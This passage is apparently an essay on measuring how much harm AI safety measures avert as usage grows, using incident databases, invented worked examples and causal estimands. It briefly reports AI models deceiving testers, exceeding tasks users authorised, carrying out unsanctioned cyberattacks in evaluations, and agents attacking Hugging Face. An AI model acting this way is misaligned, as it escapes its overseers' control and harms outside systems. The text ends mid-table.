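# Estimating the downstream effects of AI safety measures as deployment grows

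## Why counts of harm do not show whether a safety measure worked

AI safety measures are changes that people make to reduce harm from an AI system. A company may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs or outputs, monitor for abuse, limit who gets access, or hold back a release. All of these have drawbacks, such as expense, slower responses, or less usefulness to honest users, so it matters how much harm they prevent. Comparing the number of harmful events before and after a measure does not show this, because many other things change between the two periods. People use AI systems more every month, and developers replace the systems several times a year.

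Reported AI incidents have risen while safety work has grown, but this alone does not show that the safety work is failing. The AI Incident Database, an open repository launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter in the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) gives a rise of 56.4% for the year before. Over the same period, more governments set up AI safety institutes, and the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey.

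Use grew too. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, 700 million in August and 800 million in October, according to company figures in Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. It reached 900 million in late February 2026, as CTV News reported. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's "collective" weekly users at 1.2 billion, 2.4 times the ChatGPT figure from eighteen months earlier, though this total may include other products. AI may therefore have become safer per use while incidents rose because people used it more. Incident counts can't show whether this happened, partly because of how people compile them, but even perfect counts couldn't show it.

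### What the incident counts contain

Human editors decide what enters the AI Incident Database, so its counts depend heavily on where they look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, described the 148 entries added from May to July 2026. They included a cluster of incidents in Kosovo, which he found after reports of manipulated media around an election there led him to read the local press closely and then work backwards in time. He warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. His roundup for the previous quarter counted 109 new entries, many of them for older events that he found by searching Balkan news sources. The counts alone do not show how much of the 36% rise came from more incidents and how much from changes in what he read.

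The counts for past years also change as editors add older reports. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* gives the total for 2025 as 346, which was the count in January 2026, and the later AI Index gives 362. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's editors added a news report from October 2022 about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. A comparison of this year's count with last year's is therefore uneven, because editors have had more time to add last year's incidents.

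That Kansas case also shows how broad the database is. It covers licence-plate readers, robotaxis, facial recognition and forged court citations as well as chatbots. Cybernews researchers found, according to Voice&Data, that 179 of the 346 incidents involved synthetic voices, video or images that impersonated someone, and that ChatGPT was named in only 35. In most incidents, no AI system was named. Dividing the year's incidents by the number of ChatGPT users would therefore not give a valid rate, since most of the incidents have no known connection with those users.

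The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a larger, software-based tally. According to Stanford HAI, the tally's monthly number of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles from around the world into events, and language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and everything else. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 to replace older machine-learning techniques. It has been relabelling its earlier records to match, but until it finishes, long-term trends mix two ways of counting. Articles are added to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to be entered as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news can be counted more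 than once.

Because the monitor draws on news, the OECD can also compare incidents with the total volume of AI news. A talk by its team, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reports that the absolute number of incidents is rising while the number relative to all AI-related news events is stable. According to the home page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents are even falling as a share of AI news. These comparisons suggest that AI news isn't increasingly about disasters, but they are a poor guide to safety. If newspapers doubled their coverage of chip deals and stock offerings, the share of incidents would drop without anyone being safer. An OECD working paper on the same data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each one's share of coverage over time, which measures media attention, as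 the title indicates.

In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. One could cite the first result as evidence that safety held steady or the second as evidence that it got worse, but neither is adjusted for how much more AI the same organisations were using.

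### Exposure, harm rate and severity

Suppose now that someone could count every harmful event without error. The count would still mix several quantities that a safety measure affects in different ways, if it affects them at all. The standard way to separate them is an identity:

**total harm = exposure × harm rate × severity**

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could occur, such as conversations for a chatbot or miles for a driverless car. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and severity is the average harm per event, measured in a relevant unit such as injuries or dollars. Multiplying the three gives total harm by definition, so no data could contradict the equation, and by itself it explains nothing. It is useful because it keeps people from mistaking a change in one factor for a change in another.

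When exposure grows and severity stays the same, total harm also grows unless the harm rate falls enough to offset it. With 2.4 times the exposure, the rate must fall to 1/2.4 of its original level, a drop of 58%, before the total stops rising. A measure that halved the harm per use would be excellent, but the total would still have risen by 20% over those eighteen months. If use of a service is declining, a useless filter will seem to work because fewer people are exposed to harm.

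A rate is better than a total, but it needs a denominator, and deployment scale (how much people use a system) can be measured in several ways. The number of users is the most familiar measure, but it can be a bad proxy for use. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, recorded figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Between 2023 and October 2025, weekly ChatGPT users grew from 100 million to over 800 million, while traffic through the company's API, which other firms' software uses to call its models, grew from 200 million to 6 billion tokens a minute. (A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word.) Users grew about eightfold and traffic thirtyfold. In a 2026 announcement, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 15 billion tokens a minute. If the number of harmful events had stayed constant between October 2025 and that announcement,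 the rate per user would have fallen by about a tenth and the rate per token by 60%. API traffic comes largely from different customers than ChatGPT's users, so neither rate is right for the company as a whole. Still, the two rates differ enough that the choice of denominator could determine whether a safety measure appears to have worked.

A raw before-and-after comparison is sometimes good enough. In July 2025 xAI updated its chatbot Grok in a way that relaxed the safety filters, and within hours users of the social network X were sharing screenshots of antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies, as Stanford HAI recounts. Use of Grok can't have grown much in a few hours, so it's reasonable to blame the update for such a large and sudden change in behaviour, though the timing alone can't separate the relaxed filters from anything else xAI changed that day. xAI then temporarily suspended Grok's text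 replies, which illustrates the identity because cutting exposure to zero would have stopped hateful replies whether or not the filters worked.

### What changes along with the measure

Most measures are less dramatic than that, and their effects take months to appear in the records. During those months, at least three other things change: the amount of use, the system itself, and the way people detect harm.

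Counts of harm also depend on how much the system is used, as the figures above show, and on other changes to the system. Developers rarely release a safety measure alone. A new filter tends to arrive with a new model, which may be better at recognising dangerous requests or better at carrying them out. If harm falls after such a release, the filter, the model or both may have caused the drop.

Counts of harm also depend on how much of it is detected and reported, which is easy to overlook. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how OpenAI introduced a new way of reporting misalignment (roughly, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) and disclosed six more incidents at the same time. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a jump in September 2026, regardless of when the incidents happened. Governments can also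 affect how many incidents are recorded. An entry in the OECD's monitor describes an Australian plan, prompted by an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website, for a regulator that would set strict standards and require companies to report incidents rapidly. If both the standards and the reporting rule work, harm in Australia will fall while recorded harm rises. Monitoring is the most extreme example, because the first visible result of this safety measure is usually a longer list of problems.

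A confounder, in this setting, is something that affects both whether a developer adopts a safety measure and how much harm occurs. Growth is one example. A chatbot that gains a hundred million users will be misused more, and it will also draw more attention from journalists and regulators, who press the company for safeguards. Harm and safeguards then rise together even if every safeguard works. The release of a more capable model is another confounder, because greater capability gives a company a reason to add protections and also changes what can go wrong. Confounding can make a good measure look harmful or a worthless one look good, and collecting the same data for longer won't correct this.

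Showing whether a safety measure worked requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same period without the measure. Using last quarter as a stand-in for the counterfactual is only as reliable as the assumption that nothing else important changed. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so anyone estimating a measure's effect has to construct it, and even specifying which world without the measure they mean takes some care.

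### An invented assistant

In an invented example, people hold 100 million conversations with a company's chat assistant in the first quarter of the year. Of every 100,000 conversations, 40 contain a harmful response, which makes 40,000 harmful responses. At the start of the second quarter, the company introduces a safety measure and a new model on the same day. The assistant is popular, and the number of conversations triples.

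| Invented assistant | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Harmful responses per 100,000 conversations (harm rate) | 40 | 20 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful responses in total | 40,000 | 60,000 | × 1.5 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that harmful responses are equally severe in both quarters and that the company finds all of them, which no real company does. A critic can correctly say that harm rose by half after the company introduced its measure, and the company can correctly reply that its assistant became twice as safe. Neither figure shows what effect the measure had.

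The critic's figure is a misleading measure of the policy's effect because it includes the effect of growth in conversations. At the old rate, 300 million conversations would have produced 120,000 harmful responses, so the actual total of 60,000 is little evidence that the safety measure made things worse. But a new model was introduced at the same time and may explain part of the difference, so we can't conclude that the safety measure prevented 60,000 harmful responses.

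The table is consistent with many different assumptions about how the new model would have behaved without the measure. If the model was better behaved, it might have produced 20 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations unaided, in which case the measure prevented nothing. If it was more capable and more compliant, it might have produced 50. There would then have been 150,000 harmful responses in the second quarter, and the measure prevented 90,000 of them, 50% more than the press office claimed. The rate without the measure could also have been 15, if the measure somehow interfered with the new model's own caution, in which case the measure caused 15,000 harmful responses.

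These sums also depend on the assumption that the second quarter would have had 300 million conversations without the measure. Some new users may have come because the assistant had a reputation for safety, and other people may have stayed away because it refused too much. Even complete company logs for the two quarters would not show how many conversations the second quarter would have had without the measure, or what the harm rate would have been.

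## What the effect of a safety measure is

The launch of a safety measure can have several real effects, and they can differ in sign. We therefore have to choose which effect to measure before estimating what the invented assistant's second quarter would have looked like without the measure. Statisticians call the chosen effect the estimand. A plainer name is the target effect.

### Two worlds, one period

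To define a target effect, choose a population and a period, such as everyone who might use the assistant between April and June. Let Y(1) be the total harm over that period if the company introduces the measure, and Y(0) the total harm over the same period if it does not. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because both are possible until the company decides and only one of them ever happens. Then:

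**target effect = Y(1) − Y(0)**

A negative effect means that the measure reduced harm. Harm averted is the effect with its sign reversed, and is usually easier to talk about. The effect compares harm with and without the measure over the same months, so anything that would have happened anyway (a new model, a wave of press attention, ordinary growth) is present in both cases. Anything the measure itself caused happens only in the case with the measure, so it counts as part of the effect.

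Researchers more often write this definition for individuals than for whole companies. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026), a methods paper on experiments in which people talk with an AI, defines the effect as the average difference between each person's outcome under one assigned condition and the same person's outcome under another. An experiment can recover this average under two main assumptions. The first is that assignment is unrelated to how people would have fared in either condition, which randomisation ensures. The second is no interference, meaning that each person's outcome depends only on their own assignment. Safety measures can easily violate the second assumption. If a company filters half its accounts, a user who gets a refusal may ask a friend in the other half. The company-wide definition avoids this problem because everyone gets the measure in one world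 and nobody does in the other. But it compares outcomes for a single company in a single second quarter, so there is nothing to average over.

The same paper points out that an experimental condition is often a bundle. In its running example, participants receive either a civil or an uncivil opening message, and the AI also follows specific rules about how to reply. A simple comparison therefore measures the effect of being assigned to the whole bundle, whatever then happens in the conversation. For a filter, this means averaging over all conversations, including those in which the filter never fired. The average effect of switching it on may be tiny even if it makes a large difference in the few conversations it interrupts.

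There are more effects to choose from with AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps. For a monitor that can interrupt an agent partway through a task, *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) separates the effect of one interruption when the monitor stays on afterwards, the effect of one interruption when no others follow, and the "policy gain", which compares using the monitor throughout the task with never interrupting. A company deciding whether to run the monitor needs the policy gain. Adding up the effects of single interruptions generally won't give it, because an early interruption changes which situations the agent faces later.

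### The invented assistant again

In the invented example, people had 300 million conversations in the second quarter, and 20 of every 100,000 contained a harmful response, for a total of 60,000. The measure's effect can mean three things. The effect per use is how much the measure changed the harm rate. The harm averted at fixed use is that change multiplied by a fixed number of conversations. The net harm averted also accounts for the conversations that the measure attracted or drove away.

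The press office's claim of 60,000 averted is right only if the rate would have stayed at the first quarter's 40 without the measure. Suppose instead that the new model would have had a rate of 30 without the measure, which the company could find by running both versions side by side. The total would then have been 90,000, so the measure averted 30,000 and the new model accounts for the other 30,000.

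So far we have assumed that the number of conversations is the same with and without the safety measure, but it may differ. Induced use is use that exists only because the measure made it possible or attractive, as when a school allows an assistant because it has a filter. If 100 million of the 300 million conversations are induced, there would have been 200 million without the measure. At a rate of 30 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations, those would have produced 60,000 harmful responses. The same number occurred with the measure, so its net effect on harm is zero.

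Displaced use is use that moves to or from another provider because of the measure. Suppose those 100 million conversations would otherwise have taken place on a rival's assistant with a rate of 50 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations. Without the measure, the rival's users would have received 50,000 harmful responses on top of the 60,000 at the company, and the measure averted 50,000.

| What would have happened without the measure (invented) | Conversations and harmful responses per 100,000 | Harmful responses without the measure | Averted |
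|---|---|---|---|
| The old rate persists | 300 million at 40 | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| The new model has a lower rate | 300 million at 30 | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| The same, and 100 million conversations are induced | 200 million at 30 | 60,000 | 0 |
| The same, but the 100 million come from a rival | 200 million at 30, plus 100 million at 50 | 110,000 | 50,000 |

In each of the last three rows, the measure reduces harmful responses by 10 per 100,000 conversations with this assistant. The totals differ only because use changes differently in each row.

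The zero in the third row is the sum of two changes. The measure made 200 million conversations safer that people would have had anyway, which averted 20,000 harmful responses, and it brought in 100 million more conversations, which produced 20,000. So "harm averted at fixed use" is itself ambiguous when the measure changes use: it is 30,000 if one fixes use at the 300 million conversations that took place, and 20,000 if one fixes it at the 200 million that would have taken place regardless. In symbols, with N for the number of conversations, r for the harm rate, and 1 and 0 for the worlds with and without the measure:

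**harm averted = N₀r₀ − N₁r₁**

The effect on total harm is zero when use rises by the same factor by which the rate falls. Cutting the rate from 30 to 20 lowers total harm only if the measure increases use by less than half. Even with no effect on total harm, the measure may well be worth having, since people presumably benefited from 100 million extra conversations, but that benefit should be reported separately from the harm.

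The company could not tell the third row from the fourth using its own logs, because it would have had 60,000 harmful responses in either case. The difference of 50,000 is entirely harm that a competitor's users did not suffer. Anyone defining a target effect therefore has to specify whose harm counts. Displacement can also increase harm elsewhere while the company's own total falls, as when a strict filter annoys people so much that they leave for a laxer service.

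### Three places for growth in a causal diagram

Whether an analyst should correct for growth depends on how growth relates to the safety measure. Causal diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what, help the analyst work out that relationship.

In one causal diagram, arrows run from deployment scale to both the safety measure and harm, and from the measure to harm. Scale is a confounder here, as when a chatbot's misuse and safeguards both increase as it grows. The analyst should adjust for scale, for example by comparing products or regions with similar numbers of users.

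If the first arrow is reversed, so that it runs from the measure to scale, then scale is a mediator, meaning that the measure changes scale, which in turn changes harm. The invented school that allows the assistant because of its filter is an example. Adjusting for scale removes this path and leaves only the measure's effect at a given level of use. An analyst who did this for the invented assistant with induced use would report that the measure averted 20,000 or 30,000 harmful responses, when its net effect was zero. The report would be right about the effect at fixed use but wrong about the effect on total harm.

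Frontier AI companies now require some safeguards before they scale up, so a safety measure can have a large effect on scale. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI held back some of its larger training runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company restarted one of them on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, calls the model the most capable the company had broadly deployed, and reports that the company significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. Some measures work mostly by limiting scale. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, and kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

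Scale can be both a confounder and a mediator for the same measure. For example, a company's growth in spring may lead it to add a filter that affects its growth in summer. Timing usually separates the two roles, because usage before adoption can't result from the measure and is safe to treat as a possible confounder, while usage afterwards may be part of the effect.

Adjusting for later use can also introduce bias. If two assistants are used equally but one has a filter that puts people off, that assistant is probably better in some other way, perhaps because its model is more capable. If more capable models also do more damage when they go wrong, the filter will look worse than it is.

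Scale can also be an effect modifier, which means that it changes how strongly the measure affects harm. Suppose a company has enough staff to review 10,000 flagged conversations a day. If flags rise to 100,000 a day, the team can read only a tenth of them, so review does less per conversation as the service grows. There is then no single effect for adjustment to recover, and it is more useful to report the effect at several scales. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) similarly recommends that regulators set out, for each kind of harm, the causal pathways and how the effects vary with context, population and deployment conditions. Whether the effect changes with scale also depends on how it is expressed. A filter that removes 10 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations at any scale has a constant effect per conversation, but the total number it removes triples when use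 triples.

When researchers measure a mediator, they can try to estimate how much of an effect runs through it. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) did this for changes to how groups of AI agents are organised, with a mediator it calls the funnel. The effect was about 0.20 points on a safety score in a sepsis task but only about 0.02 in a recommendation task, and the pattern also varied between models. So even a careful estimate of a mediated effect may not apply to another product.

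### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

People in AI safety have argued for years about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a safety measure whose side effects on the scale of deployment may have been larger than its direct effect. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he saw it as a basic step towards making AI systems do what people want. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, came out at the end of 2022 and became very popular. Critics worried that RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. In a causal diagram, their worry would be a path from the measure through deployment to harm.

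Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that RLHF wasn't very important commercially at the time, since training a model to imitate good human answers worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it. In the comments, his main critic found this baffling. The critic argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and affected AI research like an extra $10 billion of investment.

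Much of this disagreement is about Y(0). If the alternative to RLHF is unmodified GPT-3, RLHF gets the credit or blame for nearly everything ChatGPT did. Christiano instead compared ChatGPT with an equally free and convenient chat product trained on examples of good dialogue, which he thought would have had a very similar reception. The critic doubted this because good examples are hard to produce and RLHF gives developers finer control, including over the kind of controversial remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail.

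They did have some evidence. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated examples and a successor trained with RLHF, and Christiano judged the difference between them to be real but modest. Another commenter noted that the successor might also have had different training data or other improvements. A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began behaving erratically. Relying on someone else's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, the critic treated it as an example of what happens without the technique and called it "economically unviable". Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Both comparisons are weak evidence because neither isolates the effect of the training method.

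Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed once they put numbers on the effect. Christiano could accept that ChatGPT raised AI investment by $10 billion, once it was clear that the critic put total AI investment at $200 to $500 billion. He guessed that without the ChatGPT release, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought this money went more directly into building general AI than most AI investment did. These figures are guesses from a comment thread, and they concern ChatGPT as a whole, of which RLHF was one part.

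Another commenter argued that if people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in science and engineering. On this view, RLHF would have arrived later without his work, so the world would have been different for a while but might then have ended up much the same. The size of the effect depends on the period one chooses, and could be large over 2023 and small over twenty years.

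I think Christiano was right to insist on comparing against the next-best technique. The thread didn't settle the empirical question of whether that technique would have done as well commercially.

### A release that never happened

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* that the model had also become better at finishing difficult jobs. Withholding it therefore also kept that improvement from users.

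An effect per use makes little sense here, because the public never used GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision works entirely through scale, by keeping exposure to the model at zero, so an analyst who adjusted for use of the model would remove the whole effect from the estimate.

Estimating the harm averted by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra requires knowing what people did instead. Many will have used other OpenAI models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. For each task that moved to one of these models, the harm averted is GPT-6.1 Astra's harm rate minus the replacement's. It is GPT-6.1 Astra's full harm rate only for tasks that people gave up altogether.

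The UK's AI Security Institute also found problems with the fallback, GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, it completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the rates don't show how often the models cause harm in ordinary use. They do suggest that withholding GPT-6.1 Astra averts less harm if people use GPT-6 Astra instead than if they use an older model.

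The effect of a safety measure also depends on the period considered. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Users went without the newer model for between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on the planned date in October. Any effect after the launch depends on whether the delay made GPT-6.2 Astra safer than the model people would otherwise have been using by then.

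### Better averages and people made worse off

These target effects are all totals or averages, and an average can improve while the measure hurts some people. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example. Half the patients with some disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, so survival rates can't distinguish them. But the first treatment kills nobody, while half of the people killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without treatment.

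Richens and colleagues turn this into a definition. An action harms a person to the extent that the person would have been better off under a specified default action. In their notation U is how well off someone is, and given what actually happened:

**harm = expected value of max(0, U under the default − U as things turned out)**

The "max" keeps gains from cancelling losses. Benefit is the same expression with the two U's swapped, and the ordinary average effect equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points, but the first has a benefit of 30 and no harm, while the second has a benefit of 40 and a harm of 10.

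The same thing could happen with the invented assistant, whose measure lowers the rate from 30 to 20 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations. The measure might prevent 10 harmful responses per 100,000 and cause none, or it might prevent 15 and cause 5. It could cause one by making the assistant refuse to warn someone that two of their medicines are dangerous together, if the company counts such a refusal as harmful. Over 300 million conversations, the total falls by 30,000 in both cases, but in the second the measure prevents 45,000 harmful responses and causes 15,000.

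Even a perfect randomised trial can't distinguish these possibilities by itself, because nobody goes through the same conversation both with and without the measure. In the medical example, the two survival rates, 50% and 80%, show only that the treatment harmed between 0% and 20% of patients. Narrowing this range requires assumptions about how the treatment works. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that an action with the better average outcome can still harm a large share of people if its effects vary a lot between them.

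*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to an AI intervention meant to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. It estimates that treating everyone would harm 3.92%, above its limit of 2.5%. Its two methods for choosing whom to treat lowered the estimated share harmed to 2.5% and 2.1%. A company that looked only at the average change in belief would have had no reason to treat only some people.

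### Without the measure, but with what?

One objection to defining effects this way is that "without the measure" often doesn't describe any particular world. A chatbot without RLHF is a program that continues text, which a company might never have offered to the public as an assistant. The protections on GPT-6 Astra are a harder case. If OpenAI would have released the model without them, the protections averted whatever extra damage an unguarded Astra would have done. If OpenAI would not have released it, the protections made the release possible, and any harm Astra does beyond what older models would have done is part of their effect. The two readings can give effects of opposite sign, and more data won't help to choose between them.

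The usual answer is to name the alternative that the measure is compared with. The definition of harm used by Richens and colleagues relies on a default, as does a rival definition they discuss. They choose the default action to suit the question, using a placebo to judge a medicine and standard clinical practice to judge a negligent doctor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a theoretical paper on a guardrail that decides whether to release an AI's predictions, measures the risk of releasing a prediction relative to withholding it. The paper states that this assumes a setting where withholding leads to inaction. That assumption is reasonable for a request to design a virus, but it would be a poor one for someone asking whether to leave their house during a flood, who has to do something whether or not the AI answers.

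I find the reply convincing but incomplete, because a company can name whichever alternative makes its measure look best. The invented press office did this when it compared the second quarter with the old rate of 40. A better rule is to choose the alternative based on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to keep its filter should compare the filtered model with the same model without the filter. A company deciding whether to release a guarded model should compare it with its previous model, and a regulator considering making filters compulsory should compare compulsory filters with what companies would do voluntarily.

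For the invented assistant, a complete claim would be that, counting harm to users of rival services, the measure averted 50,000 harmful responses from April to June compared with running the same new model without it. A critic could still dispute the rate of 30, the rival's rate of 50 or the 100 million displaced conversations, and a company or researcher could try to estimate each of these.

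## Measuring harm per use when the uses change

The disputed rates of 30 and 50 are harmful responses per 100,000 conversations. A company could instead divide by users, messages, or at-risk conversations, meaning those in which the harm could plausibly occur. The same failures can look common or extremely rare depending on the denominator.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. They looked for users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury and got no crisis resources, such as a hotline number. A language model flagged 800 conversations as possibly risky. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, and clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77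 of the 80. The three failures are 0.015% of all the conversations, 0.38% of the flagged ones, and 3.75% of those in which the classifier had missed a real risk.

The middle figure also depends on the rule for flagging a conversation. The language model read each conversation four times. One flag was enough in the September batch, but the December batch required three. Applying the stricter rule to both months would have given 482 flagged conversations and a failure rate of 0.62%. A looser rule adds mostly harmless conversations to the denominator, which lowers the rate without reducing harm.

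The measured rate of harm also depends on whether it is counted per user or per message. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. One worrying conversation is enough to count a person among the 0.07%, however many other messages they sent that week. If people start talking to a chatbot more often, harm per user will tend to rise even if every conversation is as safe as before. Harm per message can fall just because programmers start sending it hundreds of messages a day.

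It helps to choose the denominator before looking at the numbers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) proposes specifying the subjects, the opportunity for harm and the time period, then counting the risk events. In its main example, the opportunity is a conversation in which a US user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the event is the AI encouraging these or failing to discourage them. At-risk conversations are usually the best denominator for judging a model's behaviour, because the rate doesn't fall when people send more unrelated requests, such as for recipes. A parent deciding whether to let a teenager use a chatbot would probably rather know the rate per user.

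### Why reported incidents follow attention

A good denominator is little help if the numerator comes from news reports. The number of incidents in a database depends on one more factor than the number that happen:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share recorded**

Mengesha and colleagues describe the last factor as a funnel with six stages. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and get the record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses at these stages multiply, so if half the events passed each one, only 1 in 64 would reach the database. A fatal robotaxi crash easily passes all six stages. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear in the database, because no single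 victim can afford to pursue it and no journalist writes about it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists emotional dependence and subtle persuasion as harms that rarely produce a reportable event.

Public attention changes the share of incidents that get recorded, which distorts the trend. If that share stayed constant, the trend would be right even though the total was far too low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposite effects. When AI attracts more attention, people report more incidents, and because attention tends to grow with use, incidents appear to follow use more closely than they do. As AI becomes routine, each incident is less newsworthy and more go unreported. Recorded incidents could therefore overstate the growth of harm for a few years and then understate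 it.

Media reports of AI incidents can rarely be checked against a better source. California is an exception for autonomous vehicles, because companies testing them there must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those filings with the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, and shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for slow reporting never made it statistically significant. Some of the mismatch arises because the database also includes incidents outside California and crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. Even so, someone using only the database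 would have learned almost nothing about which months had the most collisions.

The same researchers also divided the database's incidents by the miles driven in California. The number of incidents was flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per mile appeared to decline. They take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explained the incidents. That may be true, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the rate relies on the same media count that matched the state's filings poorly.

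For chatbots and self-harm, the counts can be even stranger. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for incidents that matched their question and found two for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When they estimated how many cases of harm each entry covered, the total went from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the new entries accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas across several platforms. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from eight to 77, but without the duplicates and general articles there was one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

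### Separating the use mix from the rate

Even if a company has good counts of both harm and use, its harm rate can fall without the assistant behaving any better, because people may have started using it for safer things. The use mix is the share of total use that goes to each kind of task or user. A country can likewise have a higher death rate than its neighbour simply because it has more old people, so demographers have a standard way to separate a change in mix from a change in rates.

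The method comes from Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, who published it in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula and relate it to a later method that economists use to study wage gaps. Write s for a category's share of use, r for its harm rate, and 1 and 2 for the two periods. Then, summing over all the categories:

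**change in overall rate = Σ (s₂ − s₁) × (r₁ + r₂)/2 + Σ (r₂ − r₁) × (s₁ + s₂)/2**

The first sum, the mix part, multiplies each category's change in share by its average harm rate. The second sum, the rate part, multiplies each category's change in harm rate by its average share. The two sums add up exactly to the overall change.

Sensitive conversations with the invented assistant are those about health, self-harm, weapons and similar topics. Between the two quarters, their share of use fell from 10% to 5%, and their harm rate fell from 310 to 210 per 100,000. The harm rate for all other conversations stayed at 10 per 100,000.

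| Invented assistant | Share of use | Harmful responses per 100,000 | Mix part | Rate part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive conversations | 10% → 5% | 310 → 210 | −13 | −7.5 |
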